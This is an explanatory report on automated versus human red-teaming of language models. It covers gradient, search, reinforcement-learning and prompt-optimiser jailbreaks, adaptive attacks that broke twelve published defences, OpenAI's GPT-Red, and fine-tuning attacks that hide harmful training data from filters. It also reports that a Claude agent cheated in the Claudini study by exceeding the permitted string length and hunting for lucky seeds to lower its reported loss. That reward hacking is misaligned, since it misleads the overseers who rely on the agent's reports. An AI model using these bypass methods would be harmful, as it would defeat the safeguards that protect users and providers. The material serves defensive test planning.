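Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used random search, which does not need gradients. For up to 10,000 rounds, they changed a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in a 25-token string and kept the change if it raised the log-probability of a word such as "Sure". The string followed a long hand-written passage. Against Llama-2-Chat-7B, the passage alone succeeded on none of 50 harmful requests. Adding random search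 raised the success rate to 50%, and starting the search on hard requests with strings found on easy ones raised it to 100%. The method also worked on GPT-4o, whose interface supplied log-probabilities. Anthropic's interface did not, so the team had to attack the Claude models in other ways.

In the third family, a language model reads earlier attempts and their scores, then writes new versions. An evolutionary search keeps a pool of prompts and uses the model to vary the best of them. A tree search develops several versions of each promising prompt and drops the branches that score badly. The attacker needs only the target's replies and a judge to rate them.

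Reinforcement learning goes further and trains the attacking model itself. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which an attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a classifier returns the probability that the answer is harmful. That probability is the attacker's reward. Training adjusts the attacker's weights to maximise the average reward minus β × *D*, where *D* measures how far its prompts have drifted from those of an ordinary language model and β sets how much the drift counts. Without this penalty, the prompts could turn into gibberish.

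Such attackers tend to find one weakness and stay there. In an example from Yun and colleagues, the attacker kept producing variations on a single request for how to find where someone lives. To prevent this, they periodically retrain the target to refuse the prompts the attacker has found, so that those prompts stop earning a reward. They tested the new and old attackers, each on a model trained to resist the other's prompts. The attacker trained with their method succeeded 31.28% of the time, and the old one 0.07%. The targets were small models, but the result is a warning to readers of red-team reports that an automated attacker can produce thousands of successful prompts and still have found only a few weaknesses.

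Some attacks work with even less information. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack whose only feedback is whether a safety classifier flagged each attempt. It beat classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing, though it set off many flags.

### The scale of the search

GCG's standard run has 500 steps of 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials in total. A person trying 30 prompts an hour (an assumed pace) would need more than 8,500 hours to try that many. That is over four years of full-time work, and about 35 times the 240 hours in the plan for the email assistant. Hu, Yu and colleagues report in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* that GCG took about 20 minutes per request on Llama-2-7B.

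Yet 256,000 trials cover only a tiny fraction of the 10<sup>100</sup> possible strings of 20 tokens. If only a handful of strings worked, a search of this size would be unlikely to find one by luck. The attack works because the score guides the program towards better strings, and because a great many strings must work.

People clearly get much more out of each attempt than GCG does, so comparing trials one for one underrates people. In the three-week injection competition, all the participants together made only slightly more attempts than one GCG run makes, and thousands of their attempts succeeded. A GCG run uses all its trials on a single string. The targets and goals were different, however.

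### Why people miss these inputs

The most obvious reason people miss the phrases that optimisation finds is that nobody would think of typing them. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later plain-language account of GCG by Zou, Wang and colleagues, calls these phrases mostly nonsensical. A person who writes by intuition stays close to ordinary language and has no reason to choose one piece of nonsense over another.

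This explains why people miss what GCG finds, but it doesn't apply to the other half of the table. Nasr and colleagues print several successful attacks that read like routine office notices, and a tester could have written any of them. Researchers have also modified GCG to produce more natural text. A filter that rejects gibberish would therefore stop only some optimised attacks. When an optimiser finds a fluent prompt that the testers missed, they may just not have tried that wording, and a team with more time or different people might have.

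A better explanation is that the model's replies can hide an attacker's progress, which applies to both gibberish and fluent text. In the toy search, the replies gave no sign of progress until the last round. Human testers mainly lack this information. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote their opening passage by hand, but they chose its rules one at a time by watching the log-probability of the first target word on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The finished passage jailbroke that model on every request, without any automated search. A red team could get some of the benefit of optimisation by showing its testers the log-probabilities. An attacker can also find a similar signal outside the chat interface, for example in the loss figures that a fine-tuning service reports.

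Optimisers can also run a new search for each model and request. Andriushchenko and colleagues fitted every string to one model and one request, so a list of strings from last year's models is a poor guide to what a new search would find. People usually reuse what worked before.

However, some optimised strings work widely enough to go on a static test set, where anyone can check for them without running an optimiser. Zou and colleagues optimised a single string on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them against Vicuna-7B and on 84% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that even a string optimised on one model and one request can work on other models and requests. Testers need a new search once the developer has trained the model to resist the known strings.

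The last explanation is the volume of attempts, which is weak by itself. A program that tried 256,000 random strings would probably achieve nothing. Volume helps when the program can use a score to choose which attempts to build on, or when a language model makes each attempt plausible from the start. A large budget may also be best used to cover more requests and more parts of the product, since a single optimiser can use all of it on one weakness, as the attackers in Yun's study did.

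### Ordinary prompt optimisers as attackers

An attacker can use the same software that developers use to improve prompts automatically, for example to make a model answer customers' questions more accurately. The developer supplies some examples and a way of scoring the answers, and the program rewrites the prompt until the score rises. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) took three such optimisers from DSPy, a widely available toolkit, and changed the scoring to reward more dangerous answers.

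The researchers drew 150 harmful questions from two public test sets, HarmfulQA and JailbreakBench. They kept the questions fixed and optimised the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. The starting prompt was one short line telling the model always to answer. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated each answer from 0 (a clear refusal) to 1 (detailed help with serious harm), and the optimisers used this rating as their score. The table gives the average rating before and after optimisation.

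| Model | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 |

Every optimiser raised the rating of every model. SIMBA did best throughout, although it ran for at most four steps. With the starting prompt, Qwen3-8B seemed nearly as safe as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 150 questions, but after optimisation their ratings were 0.792 and 0.347. A static test can therefore get the order of models wrong as well as the size of the risk. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed least, mainly because it already answered so many of the questions with the starting prompt.

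These ratings are not attack success rates, because an average of 0.347 could mean that about a third of the answers were fully harmful or that nearly all of them were borderline. Shamsi and colleagues, who presented the work at a student workshop in March 2026, ran everything with one random seed and checked only 25 of the judge's ratings by hand. They also did not ask a person to write a hostile system prompt for comparison. Part of the increase may come from having any hostile system prompt, which an experienced tester could write in a few minutes.

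The choice of surface also limits who could use the attack. Someone chatting with a finished product normally cannot edit its system prompt, but a customer who builds on the model through an API usually can. For the email assistant, the result is therefore relevant to the risk from a dishonest customer, but it provides little evidence about the risk from a stranger who sends an email.

### When the search fails

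Gradient methods work less well on text than on images, where researchers first developed them. A program can darken a pixel slightly and measure the effect, but no token lies halfway between *lamp* and *river*. Hu and colleagues explain that an optimiser can reach a low loss by working with blends of tokens. Because the model accepts only real tokens, the program must then replace each blend with the nearest one, and the loss jumps. Nasr and colleagues, who used several kinds of search to break twelve published defences, call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text.

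Another obstacle is computing time, which *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) still describes as extremely high for GCG. An attacker without the weights also has to send each trial to the provider, which can charge for it, limit the rate of requests or notice the pattern.

Attackers can avoid most of those queries by building the attack on an open model and copying it to a closed one, but success varies widely between models. Zou and colleagues tried several strings built on open models against closed ones, and counted a request as broken if any string worked. They broke 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. In one run, success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, even as the loss on the open models kept falling, which suggests that the string was becoming too specialised. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement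 Learning Alignment* (2026) notes that the latest models have better defences against such copied strings.

An optimiser will also exploit any fault in its score. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, judged GCG's results in two ways. When they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the attack succeeded on 93.3% of requests to the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. When GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful, the rate was 62.6%. A model-based judge can be wrong too, and an optimiser that works against one for long enough may end up fooling the judge instead of the target. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

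A failed search may reflect a weakness in the optimiser. On Llama-2-7B, GCG succeeded on 53.8% of 520 requests. Hu and colleagues' method, which starts with blends of tokens and gradually forces them towards single tokens, succeeded on 96.2% with slightly less computation. Most of the requests that had resisted GCG were therefore vulnerable. R2D2, a model trained to withstand GCG, is an even clearer example. Earlier methods of the same type almost never succeeded against it, but Hu and colleagues' method succeeded 26.5% of the time. Andriushchenko and colleagues used random search with a different opening passage and succeeded against it on all 50 of their requests.

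### Gradient attacks on recent models

GCG is three years old, and results against newer open models are mixed. Tan and colleagues found that on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, it produced harmful answers to only 4.0% of standard harmful requests and to 12.3% of requests to write harmful code. In their tests, success fell as models grew, from 62.6% at half a billion weights to 39.9% at a billion and 4.0% at 20 billion.

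Neither result shows that large models are safe from gradient attacks. The three models come from different companies and were trained differently, so size may not be the cause. To save computing time, the researchers also ran only 200 steps of 100 trials each, or 20,000 trials in total, which is less than a tenth of the standard run.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) used a faster version of GCG on three somewhat smaller models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It optimised a string for each of 620 requests per model, taken from two test sets, and attacks succeeded more often on both sets for all three models. Gradient attacks therefore still work on open models in common use. There is little public evidence about the largest closed models because outsiders cannot obtain their gradients.

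### AI agents that improve the algorithm

The gap between GCG and its successors suggests that better algorithms remain to be found, and researchers have begun to automate the search for them. In *Claudini* (2026), a team gave AI coding agents a library of more than 30 published attack methods, their results, and a program that tested new methods with a fixed amount of computing. Most experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent. The agent read the earlier results, wrote a new attack algorithm and tested it, repeating this about 100 times in a run. This is the same loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating, except that each proposal is an algorithm that searches for strings.

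One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that developers use as a filter to classify messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the team then tested them on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing method got 47.5% of them past the filter. Two independent runs of the agent produced methods that reached 75% and 80%. Existing methods had achieved a lower loss on the original request than the agent's methods but did much worse on the new ones, so a developer who looked only at the loss on that request would have chosen the wrong method.

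A second experiment tested whether the improvement carried over to other models. The agent practised on three older open models, using the neutral task of making them output random sequences of tokens. The team then ran the agent's best algorithm on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. The algorithm hijacked the model in all 50 test cases, while the best existing method succeeded in 82% after automatic tuning. The algorithm transferred, but it still had to search for a new string on the new model, with full access to that model's weights. The attack also only had to make the model print one fixed word, which is easier than making an agent carry out a harmful action unnoticed.

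The agents made most of their progress by combining published methods and adjusting settings. Their few new ideas were mainly ways of escaping when the search got stuck. Claude did much worse when it started with GCG alone, reaching a loss of 2.12 on the random-token task, against 0.12 with the full library. It also cheated once it ran out of real improvements. In one run it lengthened the attack string beyond the permitted limit and searched for lucky random seeds, which lowered the reported loss but did not help on new requests. Anyone who automates red-teaming in this way needs to keep some test cases hidden from the agent.

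*Claudini* argues that a new defence should survive this kind of automated research before anyone believes claims about its robustness. That is sensible for defences with public weights, since any attacker could run the same research. It is harder to apply to closed models, because all the agents' methods need gradients, and the team did not test them on a closed model. Outsiders would have to hope that strings found on other models transfer. The developer has the weights, however, and can run the same search before release.

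## People and automated attackers on the same targets

The idea that programs find attacks people cannot comes partly from work on image classifiers, which label the contents of pictures. Nasr and colleagues recall that simple algorithms that needed little computation broke the classifiers' defences far more effectively than any person could. Such algorithms worked less well on language models, where skilled people routinely did better. Since 2024, several teams have had people and programs attack the same systems. People did much better in the earliest of these studies and a program did better in the latest, but none gave both sides the same access and budget.

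### Multi-turn jailbreaks by hand

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) tested four defences, each built into the small model Llama-3-8B. Red teamers from Scale AI tried to get the defended models to comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. They used an ordinary chat window, could not see log-probabilities, and could send as many messages as they liked. Each person had 30 minutes per request. A second person started afresh if the first had only partly succeeded, and a third tried if a reviewer rejected the result. GPT-4o then checked the successes that reviewers had approved.

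Li and colleagues compared people with six automated attacks, including GCG, and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. People still did better against all three defences with public weights, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. Against the fourth defence, a closed model called Cygnet, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Cygnet's developers had reported a rate of 0% for automated attacks, though in a different set-up. Cygnet also looked more robust than one of the other three under automated attack, but people found it easier to break.

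Li and colleagues warn against treating this as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that people are better. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn of conversation, while all six programs sent a single message. The study did not test people limited to one message, so it cannot separate the effect of human attackers from the effect of a longer conversation. People also cost far more than the programs, which ran at their default settings, and a comparison at equal cost might have come out differently.

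The study showed that defences with nearly perfect scores against single-message attacks could fail against someone who continued the conversation. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, so they did not require unusual patience.

The same red teamers had more trouble with a model whose developers had tried to remove its dangerous knowledge of biology. They again beat the six programs combined, by 25.6 points on 43 questions. But they had no technical background in biosecurity and found the 30-minute limit too short, so Li and colleagues removed it and let them spend 240 hours in total. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers need to know the subject to recover highly technical material.

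### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

By October 2025 automated attackers had improved. Nasr and colleagues used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human attackers against twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of attacks or general-purpose optimisers not adapted to the defence.

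The new attacks were adaptive. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacker model received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. It made five attempts in a row at each case, reading the target's output and a score after each one, and repeated this in 32 sessions. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new versions at a time, and another model rated from 1 to 10 how close each had come to succeeding. The search could query the target up to 800 times per case.

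| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | Reinforcement learning; gradients | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
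| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Search | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | Search | 94% |
| Protect AI | Filters text with a separate classifier | Search | 90% |
| Model Armor | Filters text with a separate classifier | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | Search | 71% |
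| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a harmless task and looks for the same actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, so not every attacker faced all twelve. Gradient methods were used only against RPO, and people attacked only defences against prompt injection. The table shows that none of the defences held, but it cannot be used to rank the attackers.

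Most of the search results come from agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the underlying model made a large difference. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence. The standard static attack failed against GPT-5 Mini every time, with or without a defence, so someone who ran only that test could not have known that the search would succeed in 75% of cases with no defence.

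PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

### What 100% and 69% compare

To test human attackers, Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contest used AgentDojo, a test environment where a simulated assistant handles email, chat messages and travel bookings. Participants tried to hijack the assistant by hiding text in the material it read, and they succeeded in every challenge.

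The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common, each combining a task, a model and a defence. People succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). The claim that people still beat automated attacks is based on these figures. However, the figure for people counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, while the figure for the search comes from one run of one program.

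Pooling attempts greatly raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 99.4%. Pooling runs would help the program too. If each run had an independent 69% chance, at least one of three runs would succeed 97% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because runs are not independent, and a program that fails on a scenario once is likely to fail on it again. Still, Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs and expect that restarting the search would help considerably.

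Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than it. A company that hires one capable tester should therefore expect results closer to the program's 69% than to the crowd's 100%. Three people are too few to show how a typical professional would compare, and participants did not spend equal effort on every scenario.

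The pooled participants generally needed fewer queries than the search, and the best participant used as few as 50. The search seldom used its full budget of 800 queries, because it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. But query counts are a poor measure of effort, because a person may spend several minutes on a query and a program only a few seconds.

The program also had better information about the defences than the participants. When it attacked a filter, it received the filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. Participants saw the assistant's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them that there might be a defence, and the models had false names. Unlike the program, they also lost points for long attacks. These handicaps make the crowd's perfect score more impressive. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system.

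Average success rates from the contest are much less useful. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Spotlighting may have made the model more vulnerable, but it is at least as likely that different people attacked the two versions, or that participants reused attacks that had worked on one against the other.

The search tried a wide range of disguises, formats and languages, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among its attacks. Its advantage was that it could quickly try many known ideas and adjust the wording to each target.

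### Defences trained on known attacks

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign resemble how developers usually repair a model after red-teaming. Their designers collected or generated attacks, trained the model to resist them, and hoped it would also resist unseen ones. Meta-SecAlign let through only 2% of AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search succeeded in 96% of cases. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded every time against the other two, usually by imitating the instructions a system gives its own model.

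After a developer trains a model on its red team's findings, rerunning the old attacks will not show whether a slightly different attack works. In these three cases, a slightly different attack nearly always worked.

The evidence is indirect, because the training examples came from programs and hand-written rules rather than from a company's red team. More varied examples might have protected the models better, but Nasr and colleagues doubt it, because training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks also failed. For those classifiers, only training that kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model gave meaningful protection, and even then only against the kinds of attack used in training.

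### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI has applied this idea to language models on a large scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attacker model trained by self-play, in which it trains against defenders that are also learning. The researchers started with GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and used about as much computing as the company spends on the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

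The software starts each round of training by drawing a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a malicious goal. For example, the task might be to summarise urgent emails, with the attack placed in the body of one email and aimed at getting the defender to send a private file to an outside address. GPT-Red typically sees the user's latest message and the original email. It drafts an attack and tries it on the defender through a tool that returns the defender's actions, comments from model judges and often token log-probabilities. It can then revise the attack and try again until it settles on one or runs out of time.

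The software discards these trials and checks that the final attack follows the rules, such as changing only the allotted part of the email. An invalid attack earns nothing. If the attack is valid, the software inserts it into the email, and the defender continues with the summary. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves the malicious goal. The defender earns one if it ignores the attack and completes the summary. Without the requirement to complete the summary, the defender could score well by refusing to read any email. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights of both models before the next round.

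As the defenders learn to resist one attack, GPT-Red has to find another. Using a single defender did not work well, because the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as Yun and colleagues had seen with smaller models. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks found against one often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

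For comparison, they trained only the attacker, which became good at beating the defender it practised on but did worse against others. Training both sides also improved the defenders. On new tests of direct prompt injection, defenders trained against a learning attacker were more robust than those trained against a fixed one, as expected from experience with image classifiers.

Wallace and colleagues also tested an attacker model without special training. It succeeded more often when it read each result before writing the next attack than when it made the same number of separate attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew.

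### GPT-Red against human attackers

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' 2025 prompt-injection competition. They removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. The scenarios and goals were new to GPT-Red, although it had trained against other OpenAI models. GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

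It is unclear what the 13% measures. It would be surprisingly low for the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded, because participants in the competition broke even the most robust model in 35% of scenarios. It also seems too high to be the share of all attempts that succeeded, since Dziemian and colleagues found that this share was at most 8.5% for any model. The paper describes the results as average attack success rates, so the 13% may be how often the human attacks worked when OpenAI reran them on its own copy of the competition. In that case, the comparison is between attacks that GPT-Red fitted to this target and human attacks, some of which may have been written for other models.

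GPT-Red's lead over people, 84% against 13%, is large enough that it is probably the stronger attacker on this kind of task, but the 13% does not mean that people failed on 87% of the scenarios. In the same paper, GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the human average when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and did much better when it could test and revise its attacks. Some of GPT-Red's lead may therefore come from the tools and the number of attempts, and the rest from its training.

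Two more tests had no human competitors. In one, GPT-Red tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios it had not seen in training. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 three times each. Both made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones.

The other test used a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, installed by Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents do practical jobs. An agent called Vendy ran the machine, taking orders over Slack, setting prices and buying stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the live machine by making its message appear to come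 from a trusted administrator.

This shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a deployed agent. However, according to OpenAI, the simulation closely mirrored the live system. An outsider would rarely have such a close copy. Impersonating an administrator is an old trick, and a human tester would probably have thought of it, though perhaps not of the exact wording that worked.

### What people and programs each miss

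OpenAI's strongest claim for GPT-Red's originality concerns an attack called fake chain-of-thought. The attacker plants text that resembles the target's own reasoning, and the target acts on the planted conclusions as if it had reached them itself. Wallace and colleagues say the attack was new when GPT-Red discovered it, and acknowledge that other researchers also found it.

MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that those researchers had used a very similar attack in a winning entry to a contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the researchers first wrote about theirs. Dziemian and colleagues also identified planted false reasoning in nearly 14,000 entries to the 2025 injection competition. GPT-Red may well have discovered the attack independently and produced more elaborate versions, but people were able to find it too.

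Wallace and colleagues note that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. It has also had less training on images, on attacks that take several turns, and on jailbreaks that seek harmful information. MIT Technology Review adds that GPT-Red is not very good at back-and-forth conversation, which is how Scale AI's red teamers got most of their successes in 2024.

The automated attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* broke safety classifiers that people had largely failed to break, but it generated many flagged attempts, so an operator watching for them would have had a chance to stop it. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's monitoring through both manual testing and automated attacks, according to OpenAI.

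### Dividing the budget

People are the better choice when nobody yet knows what a failure would look like, when an attack develops over a conversation, or when judging the answer takes expertise. Automated attackers are better once someone can state the goal precisely and check automatically whether an attack achieved it. For example, they are well suited to testing an email agent that must never forward private mail, because software can inspect the outgoing messages. People are better suited to testing a chatbot that might gradually talk a user into a bad decision.

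People and automated attackers work best in alternation. OpenAI has observed that automated red-teamers often repeat familiar strategies or produce new ones that do not work. People can supply the missing ideas. According to MIT Technology Review, one of OpenAI's methods is to give GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and ask it for all the variations. This tests a whole family of attacks with little extra human work.

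Few companies can test their products with an attacker as strong as GPT-Red, which OpenAI does not intend to release. An ordinary language model is a reasonable substitute, given how well GPT-5.5 did with repeated access to its target. The company also needs a test copy of its product, a reliable check for whether an attack succeeded, and someone who can notice when the attacking model is exploiting a fault in that check.

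The earlier plan for the email assistant gave all 240 hours to testing by hand. With the same four people and ten days, the company could divide the time like this instead:

| Days | Attacking by hand | Building and running programs | Checking and extending findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 36 hours | 36 hours | None |
| 4–8 | 90 hours | 30 hours | None |
| 9–10 | None | None | 48 hours |
| Total | 126 hours | 66 hours | 48 hours |

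For the first three days, two testers explore the assistant while the other two build a copy of it with a fake mailbox and write the checks for whether an attack succeeded. Then one person runs the attack programs, starting with whatever the explorers have found, while the other three concentrate on long conversations, images and combinations of tools. In the last two days, all four reproduce the programs' successes, discard the false ones, and test whether the real ones work in other parts of the product.

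The company also has to divide up the program's queries. Suppose it writes 40 scenarios and can run 800 queries on each, or 32,000 in total. Nasr and colleagues' search attack tended to stop improving after 100 to 200 queries, and its results varied a lot between runs, so four separate runs of 200 queries would probably find more than a single run of 800 would. At ten attempts an hour, the people would make only about 1,260 attempts in their 126 hours, so small changes of wording are better left to the program.

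These proportions are a starting point, as no published study has compared ways of dividing a fixed budget. A company whose model might help someone make a weapon should move hours to specialists in the subject, for the reason Scale AI's testers found with biology. A company whose agent reads thousands of strangers' documents a day should give more of the budget to the programs. It helps to record who or what found each flaw first. If the programs find nothing the people hadn't already found, the company should improve the programs or spend less on them. If the people mostly rediscover the programs' attacks, they should test a different part of the product.

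Some of the budget has to be kept for a new search against the repaired model, and for a tester who did not find the original flaw and has no favourite way of exploiting it.

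## Testing a fine-tuning service before opening it

A red team that attacks a chatbot tests one set of weights. Each time a customer fine-tunes the model, the service produces a new set that no red team has tested. A provider that runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs produces 10,000 models, any of which may have lost the refusals that the original learned in training.

Some results for the original model carry over to customers' models. If the provider puts the same input and output filters around them, earlier tests of those filters remain useful. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) also found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that the jailbreak prompts that worked best on an ordinary model tended to do the most damage when added to its training data. They had few data points, but a red team's findings may at least suggest which training jobs to test first.

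Those findings are a poor guide to how badly a customer's model could behave. Murphy and colleagues scored answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 (useless to the attacker) to 1 (as useful as possible). Several strong published jailbreaks, used only as prompts, scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. The best fine-tuning attacks scored 0.8 or more.

### How training data weakens safeguards

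The crudest method is to train the model on harmful requests with full answers. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo and one of Meta's Llama models. According to a policy brief on the paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024), ten examples were enough to override many of the safeguards, and the training cost $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The models then helped with many kinds of harmful request that were not in the training data. This suggests that the training had removed a general tendency to refuse, and that the models already had the knowledge to answer.

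The training data does not need to contain anything harmful. Qi and colleagues also wrote examples that only taught the model to be more responsive to users. Moderation software did not flag these examples, and 10 to 100 of them were again enough.

Even common datasets not designed as attacks weakened the models' refusals, though less severely. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) argues that most well-meaning developers probably don't know this happens. A customer who only wanted a friendlier tone could therefore release a less safe chatbot without realising it, and checking the customer's intentions would not reveal the problem.

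By 2025 some providers were screening training data, so Murphy and colleagues tested whether attacks still worked on the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune. Their method, jailbreak-tuning, trains a model to be especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak prompt. They used 100 harmful examples, mixed with harmless ones to get past the screening. The most effective type of prompt produced nearly the maximum score on every model.

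Fine-tuning jobs on the closed models cost about $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours. Three of the four OpenAI models that the researchers checked scored about as well on a general knowledge test after jailbreak-tuning as before, whereas ordinary jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse as well as more compliant. However, Murphy and colleagues mainly tested questions and answers from one dataset, and they scored answers on whether they were specific and convincing, without checking that they were correct.

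An attacker can also spread the harm across many examples, or hide it in a code, so that no single example looks harmful. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, showed that this defeats any defence that judges each training example or each conversation separately. They fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, and it correctly answered 98.4% of 61 new multiple-choice questions about improvised explosives. The researchers then added two monitors of their own, which had caught many of the answers produced by earlier covert attacks. In the more effective of the attack's two versions, 96.7% of the answers were still correct and unflagged.

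Those percentages come from a narrow test in which the model only had to choose among four options. Davies and colleagues left longer answers for future work, and they doubt that their attack is the most practical one available. But the limitation is inherent in this kind of filter, so a provider can't remove it by writing a better one. The provider has to look at many examples together, or at the model that comes out of the training.

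### What providers offer and check

OpenAI is closing the service that most of these researchers attacked. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can create training jobs until 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the base models, which it plans to do on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's notice gives no reason, so the closure is not evidence that the company found the attacks impossible to stop. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company checks all fine-tuned models, and its *Supervised fine-tuning* tells customers to run their own evaluations too.

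Google still offers fine-tuning. As of July 2026, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how to train Gemini 3.5 Flash. Customers can add an automatic evaluation, such as Google's example of a fluency rating. A model can write fluently and never refuse a request, so a fluency rating can't replace a safety check. Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google's Vertex AI service did not screen training data for harm, whereas OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock did. A prospective customer should ask Google what has changed since.

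Microsoft has published the most detail about how it checks fine-tuned models. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an undated page about GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, describes two automatic checks. The first examines the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. The second holds simulated conversations with the finished model and blocks its release if harmful replies are too frequent. Both look for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Fraud and hacking do not obviously belong to any of these categories. Because the page covers older models, it is weak evidence of what Microsoft does now, but the two checks are a good example of what a provider needs to test.

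### Choosing the training jobs

To test such a service, the provider acts as its own customer. It prepares datasets that range from plainly malicious to plainly innocent, submits them as training jobs, and examines both the service's decisions and the models it produces. Murphy and colleagues have published HarmTune, a toolkit with harmful datasets in pure form and in versions mixed with different amounts of harmless data. The provider also needs innocent datasets that resemble its customers' real ones. A graded set might look like this:

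| Training data | Correct outcome | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with full answers | The data filter rejects the file | Few, unless the subject is outside the filter's categories |
| A few harmful examples among many harmless ones | The filter rejects the file, or the post-training check blocks the model | The filter tolerates a small number |
| Examples that teach obedience but contain nothing harmful | The post-training check blocks the model | The check asks its questions in a form that does not set off the new behaviour |
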